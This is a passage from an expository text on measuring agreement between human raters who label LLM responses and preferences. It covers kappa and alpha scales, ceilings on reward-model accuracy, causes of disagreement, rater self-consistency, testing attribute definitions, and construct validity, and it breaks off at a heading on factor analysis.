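In the deep-research data that Lv and colleagues published in February 2026, three of the 16 experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.412 to 0.444. Because the experts had to choose one report and the order was random, chance agreement is about one half, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. By topic, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The difference between law and the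 arts looks much smaller as raw agreement, which is about 75% in law and 67% in the arts.

Lv and colleagues supervised these experts closely, mixing pairs with known answers into every batch, pausing and retraining anyone whose accuracy on those pairs fell below 80%, and reviewing any batch with a kappa under 0.4. Unsupervised raters would probably agree less.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (*TaP*, 2025) had three PhD students compare 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. These pairs may have been easier to judge than those in the deep-research study. Jin and colleagues drew their responses from 65 models of very different sizes and selected for variety, whereas the deep-research experts saw only the two best reports for each prompt.

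Ties can make agreement look much worse than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two human annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time, but they named opposite winners in only 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other did not.

Agreement also varies between attributes when the raters stay the same. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models on three attributes. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". They both rated only 60 items, so the confidence interval for the lowest figure is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64. Pooling attributes can also make agreement look higher. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for all its attributes pooled. This is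 higher than the average of the separate kappas because differences between the attributes raise the pooled value.

Older figures are similar. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A held-out group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not guarantee higher agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the high-disagreement items that the public release leaves out.

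### Verbal scales and cut-offs

Lv and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.428 as "moderate agreement". The word comes from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of teaching notes, compares it with a later version by Douglas Altman:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
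| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa so that they could consistently describe agreement in one example, in which neurologists had assessed the same patients for multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions between the ranges arbitrary.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. An alpha of at least 0.8 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative ones. The cut-offs began as a reporting policy in a 1969 study of violence on television, and Krippendorff later offered them as a guideline for other work. With two evenly used options, an alpha of 0.667 requires about 83% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.8 requires 90%, and the deep-research data would meet neither cut-off.

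Neither standard applies across tasks, because a coefficient depends on which items are rated and how evenly raters use the labels, as well as on how careful the raters are. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students compare 720 pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale, with two students per pair. Weighted kappa was 0.43, which counts as "moderate" agreement. Dropping the pairs on which the two students were three or more points apart raised it to 0.72, which counts as "substantial".

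The level of agreement needed also depends on how the labels will be used. A kappa of 0.43 may be adequate for ranking two models over thousands of pairs but too low for treating each label as correct.

The verbal scale can also make agreement seem to prove more than it does. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three annotators who labelled 100 comparisons, calls this "substantial", and infers that the task is "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". But annotators could also agree because they share a taste.

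### Does human agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Lv and colleagues argue that 71.4% is a practical upper bound on accuracy for any model trained on their experts' labels, because the experts disagree on about 29% of pairs. Their best model predicts the majority label on 65.7% of held-out pairs. They conclude that it has closed most of the gap to that bound and that most of its remaining errors are on ambiguous pairs.

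However, 71.4% is how often one expert matches another, and the model is scored against the majority of three. A majority is usually more reliable than one person. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714, so p = 0.827

The majority is right when all three experts are right or exactly two are:

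p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.921

A model that always gave the right answer would therefore match the majority label about 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, at least two of the three experts would have made a mistake.

If experts differ in taste, there may be no right answer, and the ceiling on a model's accuracy depends on how opinion divides on each pair. If 83% of experts would choose one report and 17% the other on every pair, the arithmetic is the same as before, and a model that always picks the more popular report matches the majority of three experts 92% of the time. But suppose all experts agree on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 57%. Two experts still agree 71.4% of the time. No model can predict the majority on an evenly split pair, so the best model matches it on all the unanimous pairs and about half of the rest, which is also 71.4%.

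| How expert opinion divides | Best possible match with one expert | Best possible match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 83 to 17 on every pair | 83% | 92% |
| Unanimous on 43% of pairs, even on 57% | 71% | 71% |

Any other division of opinion with the same raw agreement gives a ceiling between these values, so the ceiling is at least 71.4%, provided the raters are in effect random members of the pool and the model has no information about who they were. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model of Lv and colleagues achieves nearly three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing if the ceiling is 71.4%, but only a little over a third if it is 92%.

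The published figures cannot show which case is closer to the truth. With three raters and two options, the share of pairs with unanimous votes can be calculated from raw agreement (71.4% implies 57.1%, close to the reported 57.8%), so it adds no information. More labels per pair would help distinguish the cases, because pairs on which opinion is evenly split would keep producing close votes.

Older work on summaries gives a hint of how disagreement is spread across pairs. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that labellers in a 2020 OpenAI project agreed 72% of the time, and that using the majority of three raised this to 77%. If the 77% is agreement between the majority and one further person, it is close to the 78% expected if opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair. A mixture of unanimous and evenly split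 pairs would have produced no gain. Deep-research pairs may contain more even splits, since the researchers chose them to be close.

In practice, models have also agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other. In the study by Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek V2.5 chose the same answer as one of the students on 90.3% of the pairs, while the other two students matched that student on 78.7% and 80%. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged 400 pairs from simulated dementia care. Their agreement with each other had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, while an LLM judge's agreement with their majority had a kappa of 0.64.

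In *What Users Cannot See*, two LLM judges matched the experts' average rating for "Endorse" with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40. The higher kappas do not mean that the models judge better than people. The researchers point out that an average is easier to match because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

The belief that agreement between labellers limits a reward model's accuracy may come partly from early results. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

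### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. This gave them 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. From a sample of 100 in each dataset they developed a list of ten causes, and a pair could have more than one:

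| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
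| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one response of 356 words and another of 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

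Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The table supports this only in part, because they inferred the causes from the text. If a careless rater picks the longer response without reading it and a careful one rejects it as padded, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste about length. The causes are also open to interpretation. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

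### How the task changes agreement

Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested whether comparisons are more consistent than ratings by giving their students the same material in both formats. Two students agreed on 54% of the pairs when their ratings were converted into preferences, and on 59% when they compared the pairs directly. The kappas were 0.38 and 0.40 respectively, so the format made little difference overall.

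The format did change which items people disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as evidence that the difficulty lies more in the task than in the item. With two raters per item, though, a large disagreement is partly due to chance, so the overlap could be small even if some items were always hard.

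*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, found higher agreement with comparisons than with ratings. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 under comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 under ratings. This may be partly because people use rating scales so differently. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and between 10% and 81% of each expert's scores were at either end of the scale. Comparisons avoid this problem, but the experts still differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to a quarter of pairs.

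Researchers can also judge a rating format by whether raters recover a known answer. Yang and colleagues generated legal responses at different levels of quality. Lawyers who compared the responses recovered the intended order better than lawyers who scored them against a detailed rubric. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes versus 4.7 for scoring.

The interface may also affect agreement, but its effect is hard to isolate. Gooding and colleagues worked with six annotators to redesign the interface they used to judge summaries, adding a tool that highlights matching words. All six said the highlighting was useful, though one never used it. Mean kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new version, then recovered to 0.52 on the last 100 annotations. However, the new version also asked annotators to rank several summaries instead of choosing the best one, and they had used the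 old version for at least six months.

Raters have to listen to long audio clips one after the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), listeners tended to favour the clip they heard last. Varying the order balances this out across the study, but it makes listeners disagree with each other more, and the researchers think this explains why their alpha was close to zero.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

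Differences in taste between people cannot explain why one person answers the same question differently a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, which they should have been well placed to judge. They repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. By the formula for two experts, a person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time would agree with themselves at this rate.

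The rate was 74% when the participant had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only strong preferences to test their model. That choice is plausible, but the gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences.

Annotators can also be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again later in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Yet alpha between annotators was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. The annotators probably had stable but different ideas of when two texts mean the same thing, although most of their disagreements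 were by a single point.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using self-consistency to monitor raters and set their pay, on the assumption that a committed rater will repeat the same answers. This check would catch random clicking but not a rater who always picks the longer response.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and question whether many labels express preferences at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such labels.) They searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, 20% of pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683). In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, 36% were inconsistent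 (240 of 673).

They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%, unless raters with many similar pairs were much more consistent than the rest or the median excludes raters who had no inconsistencies.

Among the inconsistent PRISM cases, 44 involved the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. One person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as measurement failures, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because every case was selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also used content to distinguish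 non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is partly true by definition.

PluriHarms tested whether people scored prompts consistently, using three pairs that it treated as equivalent in meaning. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

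The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias that will not average out. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore select severe raters. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

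### Error or information

Most studies treat disagreement as error and keep the majority label. Lv and colleagues took this approach and forbade ties, because ties in their pilots had piled up on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. They settled those pairs by majority vote instead. The arguments for this approach are that random errors largely cancel when there are enough labels, and that statisticians can allow for unreliable raters by estimating how noisy each one is.

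Ghafouri and colleagues also think some disagreement is not worth preserving, but they do not think voting is a reliable way to remove it. If raters have no opinion, there is nothing to average. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, the question needs to be clearer. They acknowledge that inattention could explain some of their results, but say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

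The case for treating disagreement as information is strongest when the labels will train a model. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A language model trained on those rewards learns one group's preferences as if everyone shared them. Their own reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response, was better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. They also found that LLM judges consistently pick a winner where people are divided, which can penalise a model for refusing an unsafe request or asking what the user meant.

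Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the type of task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is error. Classifying images can be well defined and still leave some ambiguous cases. Identifying sexist or political language depends on people's own beliefs and experience. For these tasks, researchers should remove as many of the errors caused by fatigue or unclear instructions as they can, then keep and analyse the remaining disagreement.

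They also warn against writing rules just to raise agreement. In a study of television violence at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers focused so closely on consistent coding that the coders agreed to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Disagreement in preference studies is harder to sort in this way because a single choice can depend on both facts and taste. Repeating some items with the same raters would help. If raters change their own answers about as often as they differ from others, most of the disagreement probably comes from unstable answers. If they keep their answers and still differ from each other, they may have different tastes or interpret the question differently, and asking for their reasons could show which. Few researchers can run this check on existing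 data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely judges the same response twice in the most widely used preference datasets.

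## Testing whether raters apply an attribute definition in the same way

Raters sometimes disagree about an attribute because they read its definition differently. Researchers can often fix this before the main study by drafting a definition, having at least two people label the same items separately, and using their disagreements to revise the wording. They then test the finished definition on new items, with raters who did not help write it. Many studies skip this test, or use new items or new raters but not both, so their agreement figures can be too high.

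### Drafting and revising a definition

In a study of assertiveness, two raters might independently apply the definition "the response states its claims with confidence" to 60 responses. Both say "yes" to 24 and "no" to 22. Of the 14 they disagree on, Rater 1 says "yes" to 12 and Rater 2 says "yes" to 2. Because most of the disagreements run in one direction, the raters probably have the same property in mind but differ in how much confidence they require for a "yes". An even split in the disagreements would suggest that they were looking for different things or labelling carelessly.

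The raters then read the 14 disputed responses together and find that nine give firm advice followed by a caveat, such as a suggestion to see a doctor. The draft definition does not cover caveats, so the researchers add a rule that a response is assertive if its main claim is unhedged, even if caveats follow.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of language models that repair faulty programs, gives each category a definition, labelling criteria, the evidence a rater needs and some borderline cases. The borderline cases are often the most useful part, because raters will disagree on them unless the definition covers them. *Between the Commits* (2026), which sorts the instructions behind an AI-written program, gives the example "Go ahead with Phase A". This looks like a request for new work, because the code for Phase A does not exist yet, but it could also count as finishing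 something already decided if an earlier conversation had settled the design.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends repeating the cycle until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. Raters who join later usually start by labeling a small set of items with known answers. If they do badly, researchers can retrain them, but *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends instead improving the guidelines, which also helps whoever uses them next.

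### Agreement on each attribute

Researchers need a separate agreement figure for each attribute to know which definitions to revise. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, the same two annotators had a kappa of 0.82 for hallucinations in the repair and 0.49 for hallucinations in the model's understanding of the bug, so the second definition needed much more work. The annotators then met with two more experienced authors and settled every conflict. Because this removed all disagreement from the final labels, only the initial kappas are evidence about the definitions.

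The differences can be much larger. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", the informal way people try out models on their own tasks and judge the results by feel. As a check on their LLM judges, they had six graduate students compare pairs of coding answers from the viewpoint of a described user, either a novice or an advanced developer. The students chose the better answer or a tie on seven attributes, then overall. On ordinary benchmark prompts, two students gave the same overall verdict 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Their agreement on the attributes was mostly far lower:

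| Attribute | Kappa | Agreement when neither student chose a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style fit | 0.94 | 100% |
| Persona consistency | 0.43 | 100% |
| Workflow fit | 0.29 | 75% |
| Clarity | 0.20 | 75% |
| Context awareness | 0.19 | 65% |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.03 | 56% |
| Cognitive load | 0.01 | 59% |

The last column helps show what kind of revision each definition needs. For persona consistency, meaning how well the answer suits the described user, the students never named opposite winners and disagreed only about ties, so a rule for when to call a tie might be enough. For cognitive load, meaning how mentally taxing the answer is, even when both students named a winner, they chose the same one only slightly more than half the time. That definition probably needs rewriting. It asks students to judge how tiring a text would be for somebody else, and the name does not make clear whether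 the winner should impose more load or less.

Agreement on the overall winner was high partly because Itzhak and colleagues excluded very long responses and kept only items on which at least two LLM judges had agreed about the winner. Even so, the students clearly could agree on which answer was better without agreeing on the reasons.

The students also judged responses to some prompts that a model had rewritten to include a user's circumstances and wishes. On these, agreement on the overall winner fell to 40%, and kappa for tone and style fell from 0.94 to −0.10. The responses were longer, and several students said in interviews that they had skimmed parts of them. Raters who apply a definition in the same way to short responses can therefore differ on long ones, which is a reason to test the definition on items like those in the main study.

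All of these figures come from very little data. The results for the ordinary prompts rest on 35 comparisons between students, spread over 15 pairs, so each pair had only two or three items in common. Each published kappa is an average of the 15 pairs' kappas. The gap between tone and cognitive load is probably real, but the order of the attributes in the middle of the table could easily change in a second study. The rewritten prompts had only 24 comparisons, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive.

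### How little a small test shows

Even 50 items leave a lot of uncertainty. If two raters agree on 80% of them and use "yes" and "no" equally often, kappa is 0.6. With even labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so its margin of error is twice that of the raw agreement:

2 × 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.22

The 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.38 to 0.82. On the Landis and Koch scale, that is from "fair" to "almost perfect". The interval narrows slowly as the test grows:

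| Items | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

A rare attribute needs a larger test. In the earlier example of invented citations, two raters labelled 100 responses and had a kappa of 0.23. The usual large-sample formula gives a confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.56. The interval is this wide because only 12 responses got a "yes" from either rater, and the other 88 provide almost no information about whether the raters can recognise an invented citation. Researchers can add responses that are likely to contain one, but the resulting kappa then describes the enriched set, not the material in the main study.

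### Why the test needs new items and new raters

Suppose two raters disagree on 10 of 50 items, then discuss each one and agree on a label. If they label the same 50 items again and remember what they agreed, they will match on all of them, and kappa will be 1. They may still disagree on 10 of the next 50, because agreeing on how to label one item does not necessarily settle how to label another.

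Using new items each time does not fully solve the problem if researchers stop at the first good result. Two raters whose true kappa stays at 0.6 have about a 19% chance of scoring above 0.7 by luck on any set of 50 items. If they try up to five sets, their chance of scoring above 0.7 at least once is 65%. Reporting only the successful round would mostly mean reporting luck, so researchers need to test one more set of items after they stop revising.

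*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) follows a strict version of this rule. It revises definitions using one set of items, evaluates them on another, and never uses results from the second set to make revisions. *Between the Commits* excluded the 166 instructions its researchers had looked at while writing the definitions and reported a kappa of 0.808 on the other 512. The raters in both studies were language models, but the same reasoning applies to people.

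For *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, two annotators refined the definitions until they agreed on every label for 10 items, then measured agreement in a further round. They were right not to rely on the first 10, because two people who agree on 80% of items will agree on 10 in a row about 11% of the time.

The annotators for *SWE-chat* were all authors, and the two who refined the definitions had discussed them at length. After such discussions, people know each other's habits and remember decisions that nobody wrote down. Their agreement is evidence that they understand each other, but testing whether the written definition is enough for someone else requires raters who have only the text.

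### Six pairs refine the same definitions

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when several groups go through the cycle separately. They suspected that researchers who try to raise their agreement write increasingly specific rules, and that these rules differ between groups, so the groups' labels diverge. They compare this to common law, in which past rulings become rules that differ from country to country.

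Twelve of the paper's authors worked in six pairs, rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on three attributes. Every pair started from the same short definitions. Appropriateness was how appropriate the reply was in context, information content was how much information it conveyed, and humanlikeness was the degree to which a human could have produced it. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the definitions simple so that each pair could develop its own rules.

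The pairs followed the Lee et al. Protocol (LEAP). The two members of a pair rated 50 replies separately, then had 30 minutes on a recorded video call to settle borderline cases. The target was an average weighted kappa of 0.7 across the three attributes. Groups 1 and 2 had to keep rating the same 50 replies, in a new order each time, until they reached the target, and then do the same with another 50. Groups 3 to 6 rated 50 new replies in every round, whether or not they had reached the target, for up to five rounds. Everyone then rated 400 more replies, and each pair wrote down its guidelines. Crowdworkers used those guidelines to rate the same 400 replies.

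Groups 1 and 2 reached the target with both sets of replies, while Groups 3 to 6 never did. Lee and colleagues think repetition helped the first two groups absorb their own rules, but it may also have let them remember their earlier decisions. Agreement in both groups dropped when they moved to the second set, and they reached the target only on their second attempt at that set. In these qualifying rounds, no pair reached 0.7 on replies it was seeing for the first time.

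Members of the same two-person group agreed with each other more than with members of other groups because, as the recordings show, the groups applied the definitions differently. For information content, Group 1 judged how specific a reply was, while Group 2 considered its length and whether it was correct. Groups 3 and 6 looked for new information in the reply alone, while Groups 4 and 5 read the reply together with the conversation. Groups 4 and 5 gave at least a 3 to a relevant reply that added nothing new, while Groups 3 and 6 gave it a low score. One member of Group 5 had a kappa of 0.39 with a member of Group 4, but no more than 0.09 with anyone in Groups 3 or 6.

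These differences were large enough to reverse conclusions about the models. The replies came from eight chatbots and from humans. OpenAI's GPT-3 had the highest average for information content under Group 4's reading and tied for the lowest under Group 3's.

The results only partly support the hypothesis. If raising agreement within a pair pushed the pairs apart, agreement between pairs should have fallen over the rounds. But for Groups 3 to 6, Lee and colleagues report that it "remained low throughout the five rounds", except on appropriateness, where it stayed fairly high. The discussions seem to have failed to bring the groups together rather than driven them apart. People may already agree on what makes a reply appropriate but not on how to measure information.

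The split between the groups also shows that the original definition did not tell raters whether to consider the conversation when judging information content. One more sentence would have settled this, but two raters who made the same assumption would not have noticed the omission.

The crowdworkers were the first people to depend on the written guidelines. This was their agreement with each other:

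| Guidelines from | Did the pair reach 0.7? | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Group 2 | yes | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Group 3 | no | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Group 4 | no | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Group 5 | no | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Group 6 | no | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

These workers had low agreement with each other even though they had qualified by reaching an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers in a screening task. Group 1 had reached the target, but its guidelines produced the lowest average agreement of the six, while those from Group 4, which had missed the target, produced the highest. The exact order is uncertain because only three workers qualified for Group 1 and four for Group 2, but the pairs' own success did not reliably predict how well their guidelines would work for others. One reason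 may be that the pairs wrote the guidelines after they had finished rating, so the target measured an understanding that was mostly unwritten.

Group 4's guidelines list the score for each combination of a few features, such as whether the reply makes sense, fits the conversation and adds something new. This probably made the guidelines easy to follow, but they use much the same features for all three attributes, so the three scores may no longer measure different things.

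### How three studies tested their definitions

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 items from a public preference dataset by the human value they express, such as information seeking or well-being. After several rounds of discussion and practice labelling, five researchers separately labelled the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. Obi and colleagues concluded that multiple people can apply the labels consistently once they understand the categories. The test included no outside raters, so it shows this only for five people who had worked through the categories together.

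A sample of 200 items is enough to estimate overall alpha fairly precisely, but too small to check agreement on each of the seven values. The rarest value, justice and rights, accounts for 3% of the full set, or about six items in the sample. If the five researchers had disagreed completely about those six and agreed about everything else, alpha would still have been about 0.96. They also kept refining the definitions during the main labelling, so the definitions they tested were not exactly the final ones.

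*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) reports a much lower figure for a harder task, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463. The benchmark tests whether models can find out how a user wants something explained. A language model decided which attributes, such as the amount of jargon, were relevant to a given user and problem, and three graduate students checked those decisions. In training, the students learned that an attribute is relevant only if it could change the reasoning or the style of explanation, and they practised on examples that were not in the test. Each then gave 400 yes-or-no labels, one for each of 20 attributes in each of 20 scenarios.

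The students had a training session, while the *Value Imprint* team had several rounds of discussion, so the two figures do not show which definitions were better. The 400 labels also contain less information than labels for 400 separate items would, because a student who misunderstands a scenario may mislabel several of its attributes. A confidence interval should therefore treat the 20 scenarios as the units.

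Li and colleagues also report that the students' average accuracy against their own majority vote was 61.5%, which is impossible. When three people answer yes or no, at least two are in the majority, so average accuracy cannot be below two thirds. If yes and no were used equally often, a kappa of 0.463 would correspond to an average accuracy of about 87%.

The 61.5% may be the share of labels on which all three students agreed. Given the published kappa, that share would be about 60% if they used "yes" and "no" equally often, and 61.5% if they gave one of the answers about 60% of the time. The figure could instead be how often the language model's decisions matched the students' majority. That would be much worse for the benchmark, because the model marked half of the attributes as relevant, so random guessing would match about 50% of the time. The first explanation fits the kappa well, but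 confirming it would require the labels themselves.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) used many more raters but few items. In its benchmark, a user's preferences are inferred from past bookings and purchases. For example, a cheap restaurant and a free attraction both count as signs of a preference for low cost. Nineteen annotators sorted 27 such values into low cost, high cost or neither, and party sizes from one to four into solo, group or neither. Fleiss' kappa was 0.701 for cost and 0.880 for party size.

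The second figure is based on only four items. The 19 annotators made 76 judgements about party size, and all but two (97.4%) matched the researchers' own labels. Kappa would be 0.880 if two annotators labelled the same group size "neither" and everyone else gave the expected answers. Adding annotators would give a better estimate of how people label these four sizes, but it would not show how they label a party of five. That gap matters little if the benchmark never uses larger parties.

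The annotators' comments were more useful than the kappa of 0.880, which alone gave no reason to change the categories. Several annotators pointed out that a party of two might be a couple and not a group, so Yoon and colleagues dropped the group category and kept only solo use.

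## Testing whether attributes are distinct and whether they explain preferences

Suppose two people score 100 responses for accuracy and for clarity, and their scores match well on both. If each person based both scores on one overall impression of the response, the two scores measure the same thing. Agreement coefficients cannot reveal this because they only compare different raters' scores on the same attribute.

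An attribute score has *construct validity* if it measures the attribute it is meant to measure, and psychologists look for two signs of this. *Convergent validity* means that different ways of measuring the same attribute give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that measurements of different attributes do not. Suppose raters' accuracy scores correlate at 0.45 with a fact-checker's accuracy scores, but at 0.80 with the same raters' clarity scores. The correlation is stronger between the two attributes than between the two measurements of accuracy, which is a bad sign for both kinds of validity.

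Researchers can put these correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which has a row and a column for every combination of attribute and method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses one to compare a new personality questionnaire for language models with an established human one. The researchers expected boldness on the new questionnaire to correlate with openness on the old one, and traits with no theoretical link to correlate weakly. It matters that expected correlations are named in advance, because almost any pattern can look sensible afterwards.

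### Correcting a correlation for unreliable scores

Random errors in scores weaken the correlation between them, so two attributes can look more distinct than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Suppose accuracy and clarity scores correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60. The corrected correlation is 0.60/√0.42, or about 0.93. With scores this noisy, even two identical attributes would correlate at only about 0.65, so the observed 0.60 is close to the maximum.

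The correction must use the reliabilities of the scores that were correlated. If a study averages three raters' scores, the formula needs the reliability of the average, which is higher than that of one rater. The correction also assumes that errors on one attribute are unrelated to errors on the other. This is doubtful when the same person scores both in one sitting, since misreading a sentence can lower both scores. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further. Having different raters score each attribute avoids this problem.

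A high correlation between attributes can also be correct, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. Psychologists use the term *halo effect* for cases where an overall impression influences the scores for particular attributes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), trained people scored school essays on several traits, and the raw correlations between traits were 0.54 to 0.74. After the researchers statistically removed differences in quality between essays, the correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set of essays and 0.26 for another. The result depended heavily on how they removed those differences. When they analysed the human scores together with those of LLM judges, the same people's correlations were 0.36 to 0.59.

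A low correlation also doesn't always mean that raters are drawing a fine distinction. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had an LLM judge score 8,830 responses for refusal and for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). Refusal explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. But when Keough read the written reasons of four LLM judges, a quarter to a third of the reasons mentioned that the prompt had asked for nothing harmful. Those prompts contained nothing to refuse, so the two scores could hardly vary together.

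### Factor analysis, step by step

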